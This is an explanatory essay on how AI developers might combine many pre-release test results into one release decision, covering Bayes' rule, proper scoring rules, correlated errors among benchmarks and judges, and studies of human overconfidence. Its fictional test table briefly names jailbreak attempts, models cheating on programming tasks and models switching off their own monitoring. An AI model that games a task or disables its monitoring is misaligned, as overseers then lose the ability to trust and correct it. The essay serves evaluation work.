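# Combining many evaluation signals into one deployment judgement

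## What is being combined, and how a judgement is scored

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and outside specialists test it. They measure how well the model finds flaws in software, how much it could help somebody make a pathogen, and how easily a user can get round its refusals. The company must use dozens of results to make one decision: release the model, hold it back, or release it with restrictions. A *signal* is any piece of evidence that bears on that decision, such as a test score, an expert's estimate or a report of something that went wrong with an earlier model. An *indicator suite* is a set of signals collected to inform one judgement. An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns the signals into one number or one decision, and people can follow one without writing it down. An *overall impression*, or holistic judgement, is what people form when they weigh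 everything together without stating a rule.

Doctors, weather forecasters and parole boards have faced the same problem for much longer, and much of the theory comes from their fields. AI developers have so far adopted little of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews how developers manage the risks of their most capable models. Its list of unsolved problems includes how to combine test results, usage data and incident reports in one risk model. It also finds that developers' safety frameworks tend to judge each risk separately, and that the criteria for judging the total are often missing or unstated. According to the paper, it is unclear even whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to make the whole model unacceptable.

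### A review with twelve tests

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A developer has trained a new model and run twelve tests on it, having set a limit for each test in advance.

| Test | What the testers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security puzzles | inside limit |
| 2 | Finding known flaws in open-source code | inside limit |
| 3 | Writing attack code for those flaws | inside limit |
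| 4 | Breaking into a simulated company network | outside limit |
| 5 | A written exam on laboratory methods | inside limit |
| 6 | Finding the mistake in a failed laboratory protocol | inside limit |
| 7 | Novices planning an experiment with and without the model | inside limit |
| 8 | Openly harmful requests, which the model should refuse | inside limit |
| 9 | Automated attempts to get round the refusals | outside limit |
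| 10 | Two weeks of such attempts by hired specialists | inside limit |
| 11 | Chances for the model to cheat on a programming task | outside limit |
| 12 | Chances for the model to switch off its own monitoring | inside limit |

The reviewers want to know whether the model will contribute to at least one serious harm within a year of release, with "serious" defined beforehand. Nobody can tell from nine passes and three failures how probable that is or what to do about it.

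Estimating the probability of harm and deciding whether to release are separate problems. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) makes this separation for fields as different as cancer screening and the inspection of aircraft wings. The diagnostician combines pieces of evidence into a probability, then sets a threshold that turns the probability into an action. An argument about release can easily confuse the two steps. Somebody who says "test 4 failed, so we can't release" has gone straight from a signal to a decision, and her colleagues can't tell whether she thinks harm is likely, or unlikely but intolerable.

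### From one signal to a probability

The estimate starts from a *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurs in comparable cases, before anyone looks at a signal. In medicine this is roughly the prevalence of a disease. A clinical primer, *Likelihood ratios*, gives the example of a common form of glaucoma that affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in south India. A patient of that age at a general eye clinic there therefore has about a 2.5% probability of having it before the doctor asks any questions. For the twelve-test review, suppose that 10 out of every 100 comparable releases led to serious harm, so the starting probability, or prior, is 10%.

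What a signal adds depends on its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that 60% of the models that later contributed to serious harm had failed test 9, and 20% of the models that did not. The ratio is 60/20, or 3. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

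$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A prior of 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 for a failed test gives odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 released models, 10 lead to harm, and 6 of those fail the test. Of the other 90, 18 fail. So 24 models fail, and 6 of them, or 25%, lead to harm. A pass would have lowered the probability to about 5%, because 40% of harmful models pass, compared with 80% of harmless ones.

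So after the failed test the odds are still three to one against harm. This result depends heavily on the base rate. If the base rate had been 1%, the same failure would have raised the probability of harm only to about 3%. For AI releases, the base rate is also the input people are most likely to dispute, since it depends on which earlier models count as comparable.

Likelihood ratios are also hard to estimate precisely. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, treat a ratio above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence in most circumstances, and they give an example with a ratio of 20.4. Of 148 patients with obstructive airway disease, 42 had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 40 years; of 144 patients without the disease, only 2 had. With a prior of 10%, such a smoking history raises the probability of disease to 69%. But the ratio depends heavily on those two people,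 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to about 83, which puts the probability of disease anywhere between 36% and 90%. This estimate used 292 patients whose diagnosis the doctors knew, and no AI developer has 292 comparable releases to draw on.

Deeks and Altman add a warning that applies to the table above. Cutting a graded result into positive and negative may throw information away. A model that barely exceeds the limit on test 9 and a model that exceeds it many times over both go down as "outside limit", though the second result would probably deserve a much larger ratio. (Multiplying in ratios for the other eleven tests, one after another, would be right only if the tests did not overlap, and tests 1 to 4 plainly do.)

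### From a probability to a decision

The reviewers need more than a probability of 25% to decide what to do, because they can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is holding back a model that would have done no serious harm, and a *missed detection* is releasing one that then does. For a given quality of evidence, they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. Swets and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with breast cancer. If radiologists call for further examination whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2% using the same evidence, they catch 95 of the cancers but alarm 50 of the healthy women.

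The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed detection is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and correct decisions carry no loss. Releasing then has an expected loss of *pk* and holding back a loss of 1 − *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*). A reviewer who thinks a missed detection is nine times as bad has a threshold of 10% and would hold the model back at a probability of 25%. One who thinks it is only twice as bad has a threshold of 33% and would release it. More testing might move the probability past one of their thresholds, but it would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about all the evidence and differ only on how bad a missed detection is. They could also set several thresholds, as Swets and colleagues suggest for graded actions, with a restricted release at intermediate probabilities.

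### Scoring the probability

*Accuracy* is how close judgements come to what actually happens. *Confidence* is how sure the judge claims to be, which a stated probability already expresses. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) illustrate it in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* with forecasts of 80%. Among all cases with a forecast of about 80%, the event should have happened in about 80%. Calibration is therefore a property of a series of judgements. If reviewers give harm a 25% probability and harm follows, that one case can't show whether 25% was a good estimate.

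A score can still attach a penalty to each forecast. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. The two usual penalties are

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2 \qquad \text{log loss} = -y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

For the forecast of 25%, the Brier score is 0.5625 if harm follows and 0.0625 if it does not. The log loss is 1.386 if harm follows and 0.288 if it does not. Lower scores are better on both measures, and a forecaster's record is her average score over all her forecasts.

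The first of these comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could do well under some scoring schemes by forecasting something other than what they believed. (His own version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.) His score removes the temptation. If a reviewer really believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected Brier score is

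$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

She can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when she reports what she believes. A reviewer who believes the probability is 25% but writes 10% to get a launch approved has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.1875 if she reports honestly. Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* if only an honest report minimises the expected penalty. Log loss is also strictly proper, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Counting right and wrong answers isn't, because the result depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so forecasts of 1%, 10% and 49% would all get the same score.

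The Brier score and log loss differ most on rare events. Suppose a serious harm happens after one reviewer gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log losses are 4.6 and 9.2. A reviewer who had said 0% would have an infinite log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, so a developer has to choose a score that suits its purpose. Log loss seems the better fit for catastrophic harms, though one harm that a reviewer thought very unlikely can then outweigh years of good forecasts.

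### Calibration and telling cases apart

A forecaster can earn a bad Brier score because her numbers are too high or too low, or because she can't tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. Murphy, in 1973, split the score into parts that show which, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts. In the vocabulary of Dimitriadis and colleagues,

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

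Miscalibration measures how far stated probabilities lie from observed frequencies. Discrimination measures how far observed frequencies differ between cases with different forecasts, and more of it lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by stating the overall frequency every time, so it depends on how hard the problem is and not on the forecaster's skill.

Three reviewers judge the same 100 fictional releases, 10 of them harmful. Of the 100 models, 24 failed test 9 and 76 passed. Reviewer A ignores the test and always gives a 10% chance of harm. Reviewer B applies Bayes' rule. Reviewer C sees the same pattern as B but reacts too strongly to a failure.

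| Reviewer | Forecast after a failure | Forecast after a pass | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| B | 25% | 5.3% | 0 | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| C | 60% | 5.3% | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.112 |

The uncertainty term is 0.09 for all three. A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between models. C separates the models exactly as well as B does but scores worse than A, who used no evidence. So a judge who overreacts to a useful signal can score worse than one who just gives the base rate.

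C's fault can be corrected. Brier published a series of 85 rain forecasts with the same fault: when the forecast was 80% or more, rain fell only half the time, and when it was below 20%, rain fell 7% of the time. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones, and Brier advised adjusting the scale. Such an adjustment would not help A, whose forecasts don't discriminate between outcomes.

### Why a release is harder to score than rain

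Correcting C's numbers requires a record of outcomes, which weather services build quickly. Dimitriadis and colleagues had 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, from a single season. Even with that many, their plot of observed frequencies against one method's forecast probabilities changed drastically depending on whether they sorted the forecasts into 9, 10 or 11 groups. AI developers have far fewer cases. In the fictional figures, B beats A by 0.007 per release on average, but the gap varies from release to release by about ten times that much. B's lead would take around 350 independent releases to exceed twice its standard error, or 70 years at five releases a year.

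The rarity of catastrophes makes this worse. If the true probability of catastrophe is 1% per release, there is about a 42% chance that 86 releases in a row will pass without one, and a reviewer who said 0% each time would then have a perfect score. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data are sparse or absent for these improbable, severe risks. They also describe incident databases as voluntary, so "no harm" in the record, unlike a zero reading on a rain gauge, may only mean that nobody reported any.

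Even with more releases, a developer would never see what a withheld model would have done. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using the example of bail. A court wants to predict whether a defendant, if released, will miss trial or commit another crime, but it can observe this only for the defendants whom judges release. Suppose the fictional developer withholds all 24 models that failed test 9. It will learn about its missed detections, because 4 of the 76 models it releases go on to do harm, but not that 18 of the 24 withheld models were false alarms. Reviewers B and C gave identical forecasts for the 76 released models, so their records will be identical, and nobody will find out that C's 60% forecast for the withheld models should have been 25%.

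Researchers in other fields have partial remedies for unobserved outcomes. Some judges are more lenient than others, so the people a lenient judge releases give some idea of what would have happened to those a strict judge detains, if they had been released. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a rival company's released model, if it is similar enough to the withheld one. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores predictions for neurological patients against expert guesses about whether they would have recovered, because their treatment left doctors unable to observe this. Doing the same for a withheld model would mean checking one group's opinion against another's.

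## How much one more signal can add

The developer in the fictional review has twelve test results and could easily run a thirteenth test. How much that test would add depends on how accurate it is and whether it makes the same errors as the first twelve.

### Shared errors don't average out

Suppose several tests all measure one quantity, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks. Each result is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero across models, each has variance σ², and the errors of any two tests have correlation *r*, the *error correlation*. The average of *n* results then has the error variance

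$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=r\sigma^2+\frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n}$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of tests, *n*, grows, but the first stays the same. For example, if a model's training data included material like the tests, the model will do better on all of them than it would in real use, and averaging the results won't remove the excess.

With *m* independent tests the error variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for *m* gives the *effective number of signals*:

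$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As *n* grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*.

| Number of signals | Effective number at r = 0 | at r = 0.1 | at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 1.95 |
| no limit | no limit | 10 | 2 |

With an error correlation of 0.5, an eleventh test raises the effective number of independent signals only from 1.82 to 1.83. An equally accurate test whose errors were independent of the first ten would raise it by 1 if the reviewers weighted it properly, which is more than any number of further correlated tests could add.

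One more correlated expert usually adds very little. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed this in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They computed the error left after consulting a group of dependent experts, then found how many independent experts would leave the same error. They described the upper bounds on that number as "remarkably low", and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called the result surprising. Broomell and Budescu recount the derivation in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*

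Human experts share errors because they have similar training, see the same data and use the same methods. They may also have read one another's forecasts before giving their own, and *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models this case. All of this could easily apply to a release review, where specialists often start from the same test report.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule has the same problem when a reviewer multiplies likelihood ratios together. The fictional review starts with a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Three independent failures, each with a ratio of 3 like test 9's, would multiply those odds by 27, giving 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

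Now suppose that the second and third results are copies of the first, perhaps because three teams ran the same attack scripts. If the first result is a failure, the other two will be failures whether or not the model is harmful, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 25%. A reviewer who still multiplies by 27 will give a 75% probability of harm to models of which only 25% lead to harm. She will also overweight passes, putting the probability at 1.4% after three of them when it should be 5.3%. Over the 100 fictional releases, her Brier score is 0.144, which is worse than the 0.090 of Reviewer A, who ignored the tests.

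Most real tests overlap only partly, so the reviewer needs the likelihood ratio of the second result *given the first*. Of the 24 models that failed test 9, 6 led to harm and 18 didn't. Say a hypothetical second test also has a ratio of 3 on its own, and 5 of those 6 harmful models and 12 of the 18 harmless ones fail it. Its ratio given the first failure is (5/6)/(12/18), or 1.25. A second failure therefore raises the probability of harm from 25% to 29%, whereas treating the tests as independent would have given 50%.

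The effective number also appears when the signals are probabilities. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) assumes that the experts' log odds follow a normal distribution, and measures the correlation *r* between experts separately among cases where the event happens and cases where it doesn't. For *n* calibrated, equally good experts, each expert's shift away from the prior log odds gets a weight of 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Suppose ten experts each move from a prior of 10% to 25%. If they are independent, the combined probability is above 99.9%. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 45%, and adding thirty more experts with the same forecast raises it only to 49%.

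Kahn also simulated up to ten experts forecasting yes-or-no events. A rule that assumed independence did as well as any other when the experts were independent, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. A plain average of the probabilities wasted evidence when correlation was low, but did about as well as Kahn's full model at a correlation of 0.5. Averaging is therefore fairly safe when the signals overlap heavily, but it would badly understate the evidence of harm if ten independent experts all said 25%.

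### When free information can hurt

The reviewer who double-counted would have done better without any tests. This seems to conflict with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never harms an ideal reasoner on average. The result is easy to derive for the release decision. As before, releasing has an expected loss of *kp* and holding back a loss of 1 − *p*, with *k* the cost of a missed detection measured in false alarms. Write *q*ₛ for the chance that a test gives result *s*, and *p*ₛ for the probability of harm after that result. Then

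$$\sum_s q_s\min(kp_s,\;1-p_s)\;\le\;\min(kp,\;1-p)$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss without the test. The left-hand side can't exceed it, because the reviewer can always ignore the result and act as she would have without it. She changes her action only when the result makes another one better.

If *k* = 4, she holds a model back when the probability of harm is above 20%. Without a test she releases all 100 models, and the 10 harms add up to a loss of 40 units. With test 9 she holds back the 24 that fail. The 18 false alarms lose 18 units and the 4 missed harms lose 16, for a total of 34. If *k* were 2, her threshold would be 33%, and the test would be worth nothing to her because no result could change her decision. The guarantee holds only on average, since for the 18 harmless models she held back, the test led to a worse decision than she would have made without it.

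The proof assumes that the reviewer processes every result, weights each one correctly, and knows how the results depend on one another, none of which real reviewers do perfectly.

- Attention is limited. If reviewers spend a morning on a thirteenth test that duplicates test 9, and so only skim test 12, the new result has cost them something even if it was free to produce.
- Weights can be wrong. Suppose one test has an error variance of 1 and another, independent of it, a variance of 4. Weighting them four-fifths and one-fifth brings the variance down to 0.8, but a plain average raises it to 1.25, so adding the poorer test makes the estimate worse. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the poorer test is exactly zero, and a plain average has a variance of 1.75. (Estimating the weights from a short record adds errors of its own, as *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated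 Experts When There Are Few Data* points out.)
- Dependence is easy to misjudge, which is how the reviewer with three copies of one result arrived at 75%.

A bad prior can mislead the developer even earlier, when deciding whether to run a test at all. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, note that the calculated value of new data depends on the prior. A reviewer with *k* = 4 who wrongly believes the base rate is 1% will calculate that a failure on test 9 could raise the probability only to 3%, far below her threshold. She will conclude that the test is worthless, although at the true base rate of 10% it saves 6 units per 100 releases.

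### How much AI benchmarks overlap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects AI models' scores on *benchmarks* (standard sets of test questions or tasks), compared how each pair of 17 benchmarks ranks the models scored on both. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median over all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The methods text on the same page says 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, which looks like a mistake.) Epoch AI takes this agreement as a reason for computing a single capability index.

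Some of these correlations are based on very few models. Epoch required only five models in common for each pair, and five models ranked at random will show a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. The median over many pairs is steadier than any single correlation, though many of the pairs may share the same few models.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, work from much more data, covering 22 benchmarks and more than 8,400 model evaluations. Their measure, *effective dimensionality*, is meant to express in one number how many different ways of ranking models a set of scores contains. For a single benchmark they build a table of which models pass which tasks and subtract each task's average pass rate, so that only differences between models remain. They then break the table into independent patterns of variation. If the patterns account for shares λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the total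 variance, then

$$\text{ED}=\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

ED is 1 when a single pattern accounts for everything, 6 when six patterns have equal shares, and 1.2 when two patterns have shares of 90% and 10%.

Sha and Zhao's main case is the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, on which Hugging Face reported six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models. The six scores have an ED of 1.7 overall, and between 1.5 and 2.2 in the seven subgroups of models they checked. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice exam), have a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changes it by 0.30, the most of any of the six.

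Different subject labels are poor evidence that two tests measure different things. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but the subject scores have an ED of 1.1. A benchmark of how well models call software functions has 20 categories and an ED of 1.5. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, has only one label but an ED of 29, the highest value highlighted in the paper. Within BigCodeBench, 100 tasks that all used the same software library had an ED of about 18, and 100 tasks spread over seven libraries had an ED of about 19. A developer probably can't make an indicator suite more varied just by adding topics.

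The authors call ED an upper bound, and for BigCodeBench the bound is very loose. Only about eight of the benchmark's patterns were stronger than chance would produce, and only two or three reappeared reliably when the authors split the models into halves. ED also depends on which models are in the sample. On the leaderboard it fell to 1.4 among fairly strong models and rose again to 2.5 among the strongest, which are closest to the models that worry a release committee. The paper is a preprint with placeholder entries in its reference list, and it reports the same decline on one coding benchmark as both 28% and 17%. I trust its finding of heavy overlap on the leaderboard more than its exact dimension counts.

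### Why 0.73 is not an error correlation

In the formula for the effective number, *r* is the correlation between the benchmarks' errors. Epoch's 0.73 is a correlation between scores, so it is a mistake to use it as *r*. Doing so would make 17 benchmarks count as 1.3. Scores can correlate because the benchmarks share errors, but also because some models are more able than others and every benchmark reflects that.

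Suppose true ability accounts for a share *a* of the variance in each benchmark's scores, and error for the rest. The correlation between two benchmarks' scores is then

$$R=a+(1-a)r$$

Many combinations of *a* and *r* give an *R* of 0.73, and they have very different consequences for the 17 benchmarks. (The figures are only illustrative, since Epoch's 0.73 is a median of rank correlations.)

| Share of variance due to ability | Error correlation | Effective number of 17 |
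|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 6.5 |
| 73% | 0 | 17 |

"Ability" here means whatever the reviewers want to measure. If they want to measure how well a model breaks into real networks, its general skill at exam-style questions counts as shared error, even though that skill is a real property of the model.

Score correlations also change with the choice of models. If two benchmarks have independent errors with variance 1, and the models' ability has variance 9, the benchmarks' scores correlate at 0.9. Among models of more similar ability, with a variance of 1, the same benchmarks correlate at 0.5, though their errors haven't changed. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own figures, because one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Sha and Zhao found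 a correlation of about 0.5 between a mathematics benchmark and a story-based reasoning benchmark over all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188.

Effective dimensionality (ED) has the same problem, because it also summarises how scores vary together. If *n* standardised scores all have the same pairwise correlation *R*, their ED is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*R*²). Six scores with an ED of 1.7 would have an *R* of about 0.7, close to Epoch's median. The two findings are therefore consistent, but a reviewer can't learn from either how often the benchmarks are wrong together.

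Studies of human experts often report correlations between their judgements. Broomell and Budescu cite values of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and infer that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. That advice seems right at the upper end of the range, whatever causes the agreement. But the cause affects how much confidence the experts' shared opinion deserves, which is a great deal if they agree because each is nearly right and very little if they agree because they all make the same mistake.

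To separate ability from error, researchers need to know the right answer for each case from a source other than the signals. People who use language models as judges, to label or grade text, sometimes have such answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled about 1,000 items with known correct labels. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, although the panel still did better than any single judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Choosing judges from different families therefore helps, but at a correlation of 0.34, no number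 of judges would be equivalent to more than about three independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap among its ten judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, but changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors there either.

For a release decision, the equivalent would be a set of past models whose real ability had been measured separately, for instance by specialists using each model against real networks with the owners' permission. The developer could then calculate how much each test over- or understated each model's ability, and correlate those errors across models. When the outcome is only harm or no harm, the developer would correlate the test results separately among harmful and harmless models, as Kahn's method does. Running one test repeatedly on the same model wouldn't be enough, because repetition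 shows that test's random noise but not the errors it shares with other tests.

The estimate would also need many models. With 20 models and a measured error correlation of 0.3 between two tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. Ten tests would count as ten independent tests if every pair had a correlation of zero, but as fewer than one and a half if every pair had a correlation of 0.66. Learning the full pattern of dependence is even harder, because twelve pass-or-fail tests have 4,096 possible combinations of results, and a developer would need the frequency of each among harmful models and again among harmless ones. According to *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022), the number of past cases required can grow exponentially with the number of experts when their signals may depend on one another in any way. The number required doesn't depend on the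 number of experts if the signals are independent once the outcome is known, but the overlapping tests 1 to 4 of the fictional review are very unlikely to meet that condition.

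## What more information does to human judgement

More information can't make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average, and psychologists have tested how close people come to that standard. They ask people to judge cases with less evidence and then with more, and record how often people are right and how often they expect to be right.

### Confidence that outgrew accuracy

The best-known of these experiments is about horse racing. Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described it to investment researchers while it was still under way. His team wanted a task in which experts must combine many numbers, and expected the results to carry over to other such tasks. They gave eight expert handicappers, people who predict races from the horses' past performance, a list of 88 variables. These included the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's record and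 the number of days since the horse last ran, according to *Thinking about the information basis of analysis* (2012), a blog post that copies a retelling from a book for intelligence analysts. Each handicapper picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables he would most want, and judged races with each amount.

*Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reproduces what Slovic told his audience about the results. Average accuracy was as good with five variables as with 10, 20 or 40, but all eight handicappers became more confident as the number of variables increased. Slovic warned that the flat average was somewhat misleading, because three handicappers got worse with more information, two got better and three stayed about the same. With only eight people, a split like that could easily arise by chance even if the extra variables had no effect on anyone's accuracy. The rise in confidence is harder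 to attribute to chance, because if each handicapper's confidence had been equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would have become more confident only one time in 256.

Slovic's team also tested the handicappers' consistency by having them judge races a second time. The team recorded how often a handicapper changed his predicted winner, how many of his top five places changed, and how far the horses moved in his ranking. On all three measures the handicappers were quite inconsistent, and they became more inconsistent when they had more variables.

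The percentages people usually quote for this study come from later retellings. According to one of them, a teaching text called *Additional information*, the handicappers picked 17% of the winners in ten-horse races at every level of information. They expected to pick 19% with five variables, 24% with ten and over 30% with 40.

Accuracy may have stayed flat because the handicappers chose their best five variables first and the other 35 probably overlapped heavily with them. If the variables' errors had a correlation of 0.5, going from five to 40 would raise the effective number of signals only from 1.7 to 1.95. A perfect reasoner might also have gained very little accuracy from the extra variables, but her confidence would hardly have risen.

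Oskamp (1965) had already found something similar among people judging a clinical case. His 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest students, read one man's life history in four parts. After each part they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. They got 26% right after the first part and 28% after the last. Guessing among the five options would have given 20%. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. All 25 questions were about one patient, so accuracy may have stayed low partly because his case was unusual, but that would not justify the judges' confidence.

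Tsai, Klayman and Hastie found in three studies that giving people more information increased their confidence more than their accuracy (*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, 2008). The psychologist Art Markman describes one of the studies in *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). College football experts predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams, starting with six measures of each team's performance and receiving six more at a time until they had 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% with the first six measures to 67% with all 30, while their confidence rose from 68% to 79%.

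The gain of four percentage points in accuracy might be worth having, although Markman treats accuracy as more or less unchanged. The Brier score gives a way to weigh the gain against the overconfidence. Suppose for simplicity that every prediction carried the average confidence. With six measures, the expected penalty is (0.68 − 0.63)² + 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.236. With 30 measures, it is (0.79 − 0.67)² + 0.67 × 0.33, which is also 0.236. The growth in overconfidence cancelled the gain in accuracy. If the experts' confidence had stayed at 68%, the extra measures would have reduced the penalty to 0.221.

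### When a true fact makes predictions worse

Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, tested the effect of showing people team names, which the football study had left out. In four experiments, people predicted professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half of them also saw the team names. The names made basketball fans more confident and made predictions less accurate. People who knew the names relied less on the statistics, partly because they preferred to bet on familiar teams even when the statistics favoured the other side. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed that the names had helped.

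A team's name can be useful evidence. Someone who knows a star player has just returned from injury could use the name to improve on the win record. The fans predicted less accurately because they let the names, which they found meaningful, displace two signals that predicted the result better. Something similar could happen in a release review if a vivid transcript of one alarming conversation drew attention away from a test with a good track record.

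Handzic (2001), in *Does More Information Lead to Better Informing?*, summarises an experiment by Davis and colleagues (1994) in which both redundant and new information made forecasters of company earnings more confident and less accurate. Handzic's own experiment seems to show similar harm, though it is weaker than it first appears. She asked 28 graduate students to set daily production for a fictional ice-cream seller at Bondi Beach. Half saw one factor that affects demand, and the rest saw three: air temperature, sunshine and the number of visitors. A statistical formula could account for 66% of the variation in sales with one factor and 87% with three.

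Handzic compared the students' errors with those of a simple rule that used none of the three factors, which was to make tomorrow the amount that sold today. Errors averaged 0.94 times the rule's for students with one factor and 1.15 times for students with three, so the better-informed group did worse than the rule. But Handzic's statistical test treats each student's 30 decisions as independent. If a student's errors had a correlation of just 0.1 from day to day, the 30 decisions would count as about eight independent ones, and chance could easily produce the gap between the groups.

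She also divided the students' errors by those of the best formula for each group, and this ratio rose from 2.7 with one factor to 4.0 with three. But the formula's typical error falls by more than a third when it has all three factors, so the ratio would have risen to about 4.4 even if the students' errors had stayed the same size. The experiment is good evidence that students failed to use two helpful factors, but much weaker evidence that those factors made their judgements worse.

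### Studies in which people gained

Other experiments found benefits. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked some participants for a best estimate and others for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges were too narrow, as they usually are in such studies, so people were overconfident. But with more information, the predictions became more accurate and the ranges became wider, and both changes reduced the overconfidence. Participants gave their most extreme estimates, and seemed most certain of them, when they knew least. One plausible explanation is that several facts can conflict and make people more cautious.

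In a later experiment, from 1988, the same two researchers had students predict baseball teams' results. According to Handzic's summary, more information made the students more confident and more accurate. She also describes a study by Casey (1980) in which loan officers predicted which companies would go bankrupt. Officers with a moderate amount of information did significantly better than those with less, but the group with the most information didn't show these gains.

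*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* also found that people who collected more information made better predictions. They scored higher on a measure of willingness to consider evidence against their own views, so their success may have come partly from how they handled the information. The paper limits its claim to cases where the available information predicts the outcome.

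Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, found the clearest gains, although they had suspected that studying a few solved examples would give people false confidence in a hopeless task. In one task, students looked at ten handwriting samples for five minutes and then judged whether ten new samples came from Americans or Europeans. Half of the students saw the first ten samples labelled with the right answers, and half saw them without labels. Other groups did the same with descriptions of stomach ulcers (malignant or benign), share prices, horse races and children's drawings. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

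| Task | Correct, without labels | Correct, with labels | Confidence, without labels | Confidence, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 53% | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Ulcers | 59% | 76% | 60% | 70% |
| Share prices | 44% | 49% | 67% | 64% |
| Horse races | 39% | 42% | 65% | 60% |
| Children's drawings | 52% | 54% | 68% | 67% |

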